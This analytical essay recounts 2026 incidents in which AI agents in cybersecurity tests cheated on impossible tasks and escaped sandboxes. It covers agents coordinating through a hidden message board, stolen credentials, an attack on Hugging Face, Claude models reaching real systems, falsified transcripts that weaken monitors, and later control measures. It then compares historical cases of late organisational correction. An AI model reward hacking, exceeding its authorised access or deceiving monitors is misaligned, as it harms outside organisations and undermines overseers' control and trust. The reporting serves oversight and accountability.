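OpenAI tests how well a new model can find and exploit security weaknesses to learn what safeguards the public version will need. Testers turn off the filters that block dangerous requests in released models, because those filters would hide what the model can do. Anthropic also reduces safeguards for such tests and lets outside organisations run some of them. During a test, the sandbox is the main protection for anyone outside the test.

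One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness gives an attacker no way in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before July 2026. An agent that can't do a task should stop, but reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, can teach it to look for a way to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

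At this scale, even a rare escape becomes likely. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its sandbox. A company that launches 30,000 agents should expect about three escapes, and the chance of having none is:

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

This assumes that the agents work separately. If they can leave one another messages, the first agent to get out can tell the others how.

### Warnings from April to July

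In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the first sign of trouble to 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal service meant only to supply software. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking for a file that its task required. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet and were using strangers' login credentials on Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data.

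An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents already had administrator control of the service, and they carried on for another week until the service failed under the load on 4 July.

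Responders took the service offline the next day, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had got back onto the internet and built a new message board.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A team had seen it in May, and the staff on call in June also knew about it, but this knowledge was scattered across the company.

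The people who made the decision of 27 June had the main facts, so poor communication does not explain it. They may have thought it was normal for agents to probe their surroundings in a cybersecurity test. Stopping the run would have caused little disruption, since it was a single test that no customer depended on.

The repair in early July was a clear case of what Argyris called single-loop learning. Responders fixed a weakness in the software without asking why agents kept attacking it, so the agents found another weakness.

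### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. According to Fortune, the agents also got into four other services.

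Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were by then attacking OpenAI itself. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after it was attacked. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced this on 21 July. It might have taken much longer to find the link if its own systems had not been attacked.

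Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the investigators found that some did so despite recognising that it was outside their task.

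OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up answers online. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the hidden codes but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so the attack gained them nothing. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on tasks they could not do. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

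The cheating also undermined the purpose of the test. An agent could have passed by submitting a calculated code, and OpenAI might then have credited the model with a skill it had not shown. A company that uses such scores to decide on safeguards needs them to be accurate.

METR's investigation was independent only within limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from its report. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned remedies. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it can't show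 whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these agents did not need to break out because an outside test environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told the models they had none. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

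For the other cases, this report measures delay from the first evidence inside the organisation. This can make an organisation that doesn't read its own records look quicker than it was. Anthropic was quick by this measure, but only because it had generally checked just a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a better sandbox would not have prevented those actions.

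Anthropic, which in February had weakened its formal pledge to pause development, halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

Before restarting, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that a sandbox is sealed and its tasks are solvable. They must also tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because a model may find that it does.

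Anthropic had already noticed related problems in training. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) presents this reassignment as part of the response to the July incidents, but most teams had already met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

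Anthropic admits that the spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to test whether cheating in training leads to attacks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that cheating caused the July incidents, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of faulty environments.

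### How long disclosure took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaches | From April | After 21 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | September |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| New escape (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | By 27 September |

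OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident only a day after recognising it. But Hugging Face, the victim, had already made the incident public, and staying silent would have been risky once Hugging Face knew of OpenAI's role.

OpenAI was slower to report incidents that had not been publicised. In June its agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. In the meantime, the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agents had done unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves.

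OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some of these incidents may have been trivial. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that gave access to government data, but collected only what was already public.

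Transluce, a firm that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

### The August pause and its remedies

OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

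On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

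OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting those rules. Either the attack or the evidence about Astra might have justified some delay, so the length of the pause does not show how seriously OpenAI took the attack.

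OpenAI restricted its research systems' access to the internet and put risky agents in stronger sandboxes. It also extended its monitoring, which before the attack had not covered every training or test run in which a model used tools (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Under the new system, other models review the agents' reasoning and actions and can call staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

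This rule changes what happens when people are unsure, and it might have stopped the June run. But the staff on call on 27 June understood roughly what was happening and judged it tolerable. The rule helps only if OpenAI also tells staff which behaviour is serious enough to stop a run. The company was drafting such criteria in August, and they cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because hundreds of agents had been discussing their plans in messages, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so a monitor that relies on such records can miss things.

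### The September escape

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI said it contained the incident, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model's shutdown mechanism failed.

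The August revision improved detection more than containment. In July, OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, and only because they had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. In September its monitoring worked and the agent did far less. But the agent still reached the internet because of a configuration error, even though OpenAI had promised several independent barriers. The revision was a real improvement, but it was inadequate for a company training increasingly capable models.

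OpenAI extended the pause to all training of its latest models. It announced the decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents at government websites, and Condon connects the two. But TechSpot reports that OpenAI itself links the pause to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, and it resumed training on 1 October, which is consistent with a start on 20 September.

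On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In 2025 OpenAI had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. This time it acted on a bad test result before release, but it also had far more reason to be careful, since a training pause was under way and government agencies were asking about its agents.

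### How OpenAI restarted

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

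That standard is modest, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days on routes that were far from trivial. But a company that waited until its testers found nothing might never restart training.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Agents learn a lot from browsing, so the company built an offline imitation of the web with its own search index and copies of pages, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes. The same article says Anthropic took its training offline in early October, but gives no source.

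Over the summer, OpenAI had closed one route to the internet after another. Training offline goes further because it means reconsidering whether agents need the internet at all during training. The sandbox must still contain them, though, since the agents in July had also started without direct internet access.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. A model needs the system's permission before producing each answer, and every agent task needs an approved safety case. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every model that depends on it stops too. This addresses the failure that TechSpot reported in September, but outsiders have not yet published a test of it.

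On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The case for carrying on

OpenAI's main argument for continuing these tests is that nobody can design safeguards for abilities they haven't measured. The company also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its own soon, so defenders will need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Both points are reasonable, but they justify testing in a secure environment, which OpenAI did not have.

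Another argument is that some faults appear only in use. In July OpenAI described an internal model that could work on a problem for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often tried to get around it. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, built new controls and restored limited access. IT Brief UK quotes the company as concluding that starting small had let it find and close gaps before giving more people access.

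This works when the first failures are small and harm the company itself. When they harm Hugging Face or an Australian health portal, other people bear the risks of an experiment they didn't agree to. Hugging Face has been forgiving, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. But the absence of malice doesn't reduce the damage, and the next organisation may be less able than Hugging Face to detect an attack.

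Competition also gives companies a reason to keep going, since one that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between slowing its own work when safety requires it and slowing the whole field, which it says needs governments and companies to agree on rules they can verify. It wants the industry to adopt such rules as soon as possible, but the American government has shown little interest in imposing them. In September President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

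This argument is strongest against a long halt by one company, and it doesn't justify what happened in June. OpenAI later stopped much of its training for two weeks and then for 11 days, and it remained one of the leading developers. Ending one test run on 27 June would have disrupted its work far less.

METR wants independent investigators to study what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would reliably work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so OpenAI would have had to either extend it or resume training before such an investigation finished.

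Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in July, was more pessimistic in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The September escape was in a sense another warning shot, though a much smaller one.

In November OpenAI gave four outside groups, including METR and Transluce, access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI was under political pressure to do this, having agreed to independent assessments in an accord with the White House. But Apollo Research, which will look for models that secretly work against their developers, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

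California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He cites at least 80 incidents and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the state alleges that OpenAI knew of the dangers but did not isolate its experimental systems properly, and that some intrusions exposed employees' personal data. The state wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

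The warnings of May and June partly support the first allegation, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to early signals. But the warnings don't show that the people who dismissed those signals expected an attack on outsiders. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and points to its published report and new round-the-clock monitoring. It also objects that the suit singles out one company for a problem that all large developers share. The Claude breaches support that objection, but they also mean that a court order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the practice in place.

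## Why revision comes late

The table lists the practices from longest to shortest delay, measured from the first evidence inside the organisation. A question mark follows any uncertain date.

| Practice | First use | First internal evidence | Revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of hamlets, South Vietnam | Early 1960s (?) | October 1967 (?) | None on this evidence | No end date |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November or December 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years |
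| Crop spraying, South Vietnam | 1962 | October 1967 (?) | January 1971 | 3 years 3 months |
| Air strikes on compounds, Afghanistan | Late 2001 (?) | June 2007 (?) | July 2009 | 2 years |
| Pentagon operations without most civilian-harm specialists | Spring 2025 (?) | Early 2025 (?) | None by August 2026 | At least 18 months |
| GPT-4o as a whole | May 2024 | April 2025 (?) | February 2026 | 9 months or more |
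| Calculated exam grades | 13 August 2020 | June 2020 (?) | 17 August 2020 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's agent tests | Unknown | Late May 2026 | By 23 July 2026 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's agent tests | Unknown | Late July 2026 (?) | August 2026 (?) | Days or weeks |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Shortly before launch (?) | 28 April 2025 | A little over 4 days (?) |
| OpenAI's military contract | 27 February 2026 | Unknown | 2 March 2026 | 3 days from agreement |
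| Meta's image feature | 7 July 2026 | Unknown | 10 July 2026 | 3 days from launch |

The lengths of these delays depend partly on what counts as evidence. ISAF acknowledged the harm of its air strikes in June 2007, but President Karzai had been protesting to the Americans since about 2005, and counting from then would roughly double the delay. Ofqual warned ministers in March 2020 that fair grades might be impossible, and counting from that warning would make its delay five months. The lawyers' doubts about Robodebt came before the scheme began, and the government then raised unlawful debts for four years and four months. Anthropic's delay looks short because it is counted from when the company read its records, which it did late.

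The cases are not a random sample either. Historians would find little trace of a practice that staff quietly dropped after a colleague complained, or of one whose harm never came to light. The table can therefore show where an explanation fails, but not how common each cause of delay is.

### Persisting because one made the choice

The best-known explanation is escalation of commitment, and much of the research on it goes back to an experiment in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a declining company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. The students read ten years of sales and profit figures for both. Some then chose which division would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that a different executive had chosen. Next they saw results for the following five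 years. Some learned that the funded division had recovered while the other did worse, and others learned the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) covers 119 students who had made the first choice. Those whose division did badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13 million), compared with 46 percent (about $9.2 million) from those whose division did well. Students who had not made the first choice gave less to a failing division than those who had. A common interpretation is that people who feel responsible for a bad result spend more in the hope of proving their original decision right.

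Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Armstrong and colleagues changed the subject from research to advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. On average, the students gave 54 percent of the money to a division that had done badly and 55 percent to one that had done well. The same paper reports that Singer and Singer tried to repeat the part of the experiment where the effect had been strongest, and their 96 participants gave the failing project only 46 percent.

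*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) tested the original research-and-development story on 365 Polish participants. They gave more to the division that had done well, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. The study left out a step from the original, in which students who made the first choice explained it in writing. Writing down a reason for a choice might strengthen a person's commitment to it, and officials do this all the time. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step in their first experiment and also found no escalation.

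Later studies have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports "partial support" for the original finding. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure but omits the 2025 study. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but neither is necessary.

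In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. They wrote that more than 35 years of research had produced little systematic comparison of the competing explanations, and they examined many possible causes besides responsibility. Pooling helps with small samples, but it can't correct for failed experiments that nobody published. The failed Polish replication came nine years later, so their analysis doesn't include it.

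Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but being responsible for the first decision doesn't seem to cause it reliably enough to explain a five-year delay. Armstrong and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which escalation faded as the bad news continued, and the people running Robodebt got bad news for years.

Persistence may also bring a social reward. In experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers placed more trust in decision makers who escalated their commitment than in those who backed out, and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. The trust was partly deserved, since those who escalated later returned 15 percent more money to others. Decision makers were just as likely to escalate in private, which suggests they weren't doing it to impress observers. A minister may be right to suspect that voters will think less of him if he changes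 his mind.

The cases only partly support escalation as an explanation. General McChrystal had not chosen the earlier way of using air strikes, and he changed it within weeks of taking command. But his predecessor was also new to the job in 2008 and did not get the same result. Robodebt outlasted several ministers, including some who had no part in approving it. OpenAI withdrew its own update after four days, and Gavin Williamson abandoned a grading system he had backed until that weekend. The area of crops sprayed in 1966 was about 120 times the total for 1962 and 1963, but that growth came before RAND reported its bad news, so it was not escalation in response to it.

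### Costs that fall on others

An organisation can continue a harmful practice if the losses fall on other people. Vietnamese farmers lost crops without compensation, and Robodebt recipients lost savings while the Australian government collected money. OpenAI's alarm went off only when its agents attacked OpenAI itself.

Meta's feature and the English exam grades count against a simple version of this explanation, because both harmed outsiders and both ended within days. Instagram users and students could put pressure on the organisations responsible almost immediately, through bad publicity or large numbers of appeals. Farmers in Quang Tri could not put that kind of pressure on the American command, nor could a Robodebt recipient who won her appeal in private put it on the Australian government.

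The delay in revising a harmful practice depends a good deal on how quickly its consequences reach the people who decide. In Afghanistan, the consequences of an air strike came slowly and often fell on a different unit from the one that chose it, so a strike could look like a good decision even to people on the ground who cared about civilians.

### Counting only the benefits

Several of these organisations measured their gains but not the harm they caused, as with Robodebt's collections and ChatGPT's user ratings. The casualty reports in Afghanistan could leave out victims nobody had looked for.

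The timing of revisions suggests that bad figures were not the main cause of delay. RAND measured the harm of crop spraying in 1967, but the spraying continued for three more years. McChrystal changed the rules for air strikes a year before anyone published a decent estimate of how many attacks civilian casualties provoked. Ofqual did look for harm, but it measured the wrong thing.

One-sided figures probably do the most damage during an argument, because concerns without figures behind them tend to lose. OpenAI's testers had only concerns to offer before the April update. For the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, the figures left out the benefits instead of the harms. Its budget was easy to find, but nobody could list the mistaken strikes it had prevented, so cutting it appeared to save money without doing any harm.

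### Bad news softened on the way up

Argyris's claim that staff hide bad news from their managers has some support from banking. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial loans at a lender that tried to stop loan officers from escalating their commitment to bad loans. The lender either watched the officers more closely or gave the decision to someone else, and both steps reduced escalation. But they also gave some officers a reason to make bad loans look better than they were. Those officers resisted downgrading the borrower's risk rating and committed still more to that borrower.

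Robodebt is the closest match among the cases, because senior officials misled another department and the Ombudsman's office. Pacific Command's estimates of the number of civilians affected by crop spraying were far below RAND's.

News of the agents' message board did not reach OpenAI's leaders, although nobody had disguised it. This is closer to the problem of many hands than to the behaviour of the loan officers.

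In other cases, the bad news reached decision-makers undistorted. Ministers had Ofqual's written warnings, Pete Hegseth had his commanders' objections, and the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June had the main facts. They either doubted the warnings or thought something else mattered more, and a clearer report might not have changed their minds.

### Fear of liability

The government collected A$751 million on unlawful Robodebt debts, money it would later have to refund. That averages about A$14 million a month over 52 months. By 2018, admitting the error would have invited claims for everything already taken. An official who expects to be blamed for the total has a reason to delay admitting the error, even though each month of delay increases the total. The internal advice against an appeal that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" fits this explanation well.

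Fear of lawsuits does not explain most of the other cases well. Vietnamese farmers had almost no prospect of suing the United States, yet the herbicide spraying lasted for years. McChrystal apologised in person after major incidents. OpenAI must have expected lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, yet it announced its role one day after recognising it, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

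Liability may delay admissions more than changes, because an organisation can usually stop a practice while denying that it did harm. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, citing low use, while it was fighting lawsuits over the model. The Pentagon has held back its inquiry into the Minab school strike, and fear of legal consequences could be one reason, but no public evidence establishes the motive. With Robodebt, the government could not easily stop the practice without admitting harm. Once it accepted that it could not raise new debts by averaging alone, it had no good answer to people who had already paid such debts.

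### Competition

Companies and armed forces both argue that they can't slow down unless their rivals or enemies do too. Rivalry helps explain why OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic and had to amend it three days later. It may also have made staff reluctant to interrupt tests of a new model, although nobody has published evidence that it influenced the decision of 27 June.

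Competition is a poor explanation for late revision. The Australian government had no competitor in paying benefits, yet it took five years to correct Robodebt. OpenAI and Meta had many rivals, and they revised the GPT-4o update, the military contract and the image feature within a week. Competition may even have helped there, because a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in minutes.

Rivalry therefore seems better at explaining why organisations adopt a practice too early than why they keep it too long. Unsafe testing may be an exception, because customers who didn't know about a company's sandbox had little reason to leave over it, and a company that stops such testing while its rivals continue risks falling behind.

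### A rule for when to stop

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a practice is harmful, *h* its monthly cost if it is, and *b* its monthly benefit if it is not. On average, another month costs *ph* and brings in (1 − *p*)*b*. The organisation should stop when the cost is larger than the benefit, which happens when:

*p* > *b*/(*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 10 and *h* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. The organisation should then stop a practice that has more than a 20% chance of being harmful, even if it is probably harmless, because the possible harm is four times the possible benefit. But if the person deciding bears only a quarter of the harm, *h* is 10 for that person and the threshold rises to 10/20, or 0.5.

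Suppose *p* starts at 0.1, which means odds of 1 to 9, and that every month brings a warning that doubles the odds of harm. The probability rises to 0.18 after one warning, 0.31 after two, 0.47 after three and 0.64 after four. Someone who bears the whole cost stops after two warnings. Someone who bears a quarter of it waits for four, without being stubborn or badly informed. If the practice is in fact harmful, the two extra months cost 80, of which 60 falls on other people.

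Softened reports add to the delay. If each warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 by the time it reaches the top, it takes three warnings to pass a threshold of 0.2 and six to pass 0.5. If the organisation's figures leave out the harm altogether, *h* is zero in its accounts, so the threshold is 1 and no number of warnings is enough.

The rule so far assumes that stopping is free. Suppose it costs 120 once, and that the practice would otherwise run for another 12 months. Stopping is then worthwhile when:

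12 × (40*p* − 10(1 − *p*)) > 120

This gives a threshold of 0.4, so someone who bears every cost should wait for a third warning. The 120 should exclude refunds the organisation already owes, because it owes them whether or not it stops.

The warnings must also be independent. RAND's two reports on crop spraying both relied partly on interviews with former Viet Cong, so an official could reasonably have given them somewhat less weight than two separate warnings.

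### When waiting is defensible

The best defence of delay is that early evidence is usually weak and that reversing a decision can also do harm. At *p* = 0.18, the organisation in the example is right to carry on, even if the practice later turns out to be harmful. An outsider who knows the outcome will find it hard to remember that one warning was weak evidence.

Some of the research on escalation supports this defence. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students lacked enough information to tell which division deserved the money, so either choice was rational. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues modelled a project in which people keep investing after costs exceed benefits, even though nobody makes a decision error. A late reversal therefore does not prove bad reasoning. People can also stop too soon. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, treat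 abandoning a promising project as a separate error from persisting with a failing one.

Of these delays, the continued bombing of South Vietnam is the easiest to defend on the evidence available at the time. Commanders couldn't tell how much of the insurgency the bombs had caused, and withholding air support could get soldiers killed. But if the critics were right, the harm was enormous, so less evidence should have been needed to stop. Waiting for better evidence is also much harder to justify when nobody looks for it, and nobody used the hamlet questionnaires to check the bombing's effects.

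Much the same applies to the first years in Afghanistan. The defence is weaker after June 2007, because by then ISAF had accepted in writing that civilian casualties set back its mission. It could also have restricted air support, as McChrystal later did, without giving it up.

Ofqual has a fair defence of its conduct in the summer of 2020. It knew the calculated grades were flawed, but so were the teachers' grades, and switching to them harmed later applicants. Ministers have less of an excuse, because they had months of warning and could have prepared a workable appeals system before results day. Instead, they were still rewriting the rules two days after it.

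The defence is somewhat convincing for GPT-4o as a whole, since the evidence about its role in users' crises was contested and many people were attached to it. It is barely convincing for the April update, because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could restore it in a day. The agents' test run of 27 June is just as hard to defend. Stopping one run would have had almost no downside, so even a small chance that the agents would attack someone outside was enough to justify stopping it.

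Neither a need for more evidence nor the cost of stopping justified the delay in revising Robodebt. Sending more letters could not clarify whether the scheme was legal, and the department could have sought an authoritative answer at any time. Before July 2015, stopping would have cost it little except forecast savings.

The delay in ending crop spraying in Vietnam was unjustified after October 1967, when RAND produced studies critical of the programme. The studies had real weaknesses, but the command had no measurement of the programme's benefit to set against them, and ending it mainly meant grounding the planes.

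The same defence counts against Hegseth, who moved quickly to dismantle the civilian-harm programme. In early 2025 nobody had shown that the programme had failed, and dismantling it would be hard to undo. Anyone who thinks weak evidence and the difficulty of undoing a change are good reasons to continue an air campaign should have kept the programme for the same reasons.

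## Which arrangements bring correction about

Researchers have compared dozens of abandoned systems and reached different conclusions about whether organisations stop using them mainly because of outside criticism or because insiders lose confidence.

### Outside critics and inside doubts

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused, 33 of them in North America. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 systems closely, including Robodebt, and interviewed 23 people. Most systems ended for more than one reason, and these were the most common:

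| Reason that contributed | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Redden and colleagues stress the role of campaigners and journalists, although doubts within government appear most often in their own count. Outside pressure was common once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after introducing them, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

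*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms in policing, hiring, benefits, social media and other fields. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and 16 were still in use. The researchers built a timeline of each case from public documents and found six recurring phases. Critics discover an algorithm or its harm, gather evidence and spread the news. The owner then responds to the critics, decides whether to repair or abandon the algorithm, and deals with the aftermath. Phases can repeat, and some cases skip one.

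Publicity sometimes came just before a decision. Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child abuse two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that officials used on people who might not know about them. Meta's image feature likewise ended sooner than Robodebt. Still, owners chose to end most of the 24 algorithms, and few explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had unpublished reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

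Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, looked for such reasons in 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and in a survey of people who work on AI systems. Of the 91 systems, 85 percent were abandoned after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the cases, and reactions from users, experts or the public to about half. Organisational reasons rarely appeared, though the paper gives conflicting counts (3 in the text and 10 in a table).

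The survey results were different. The 28 respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, at least nine of them before deployment. Technical problems during development were a factor in 11 cases, organisational reasons such as weak support from leaders in eight, and shortages of money, skills or computing power in six. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three cases and legal concerns in one.

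Both accounts can be right, because a database of incidents collects public controversies and so contains few projects that a team dropped before outsiders heard of them. Internal reasons probably dominate before deployment, when outsiders have little to criticise. But 12 cases from volunteers are slim evidence, and they don't show that internal reasons matter more in general. Internal and external reasons also overlap, since a journalist's questions may lead an agency to doubt a system.

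### What lists of abandoned systems leave out

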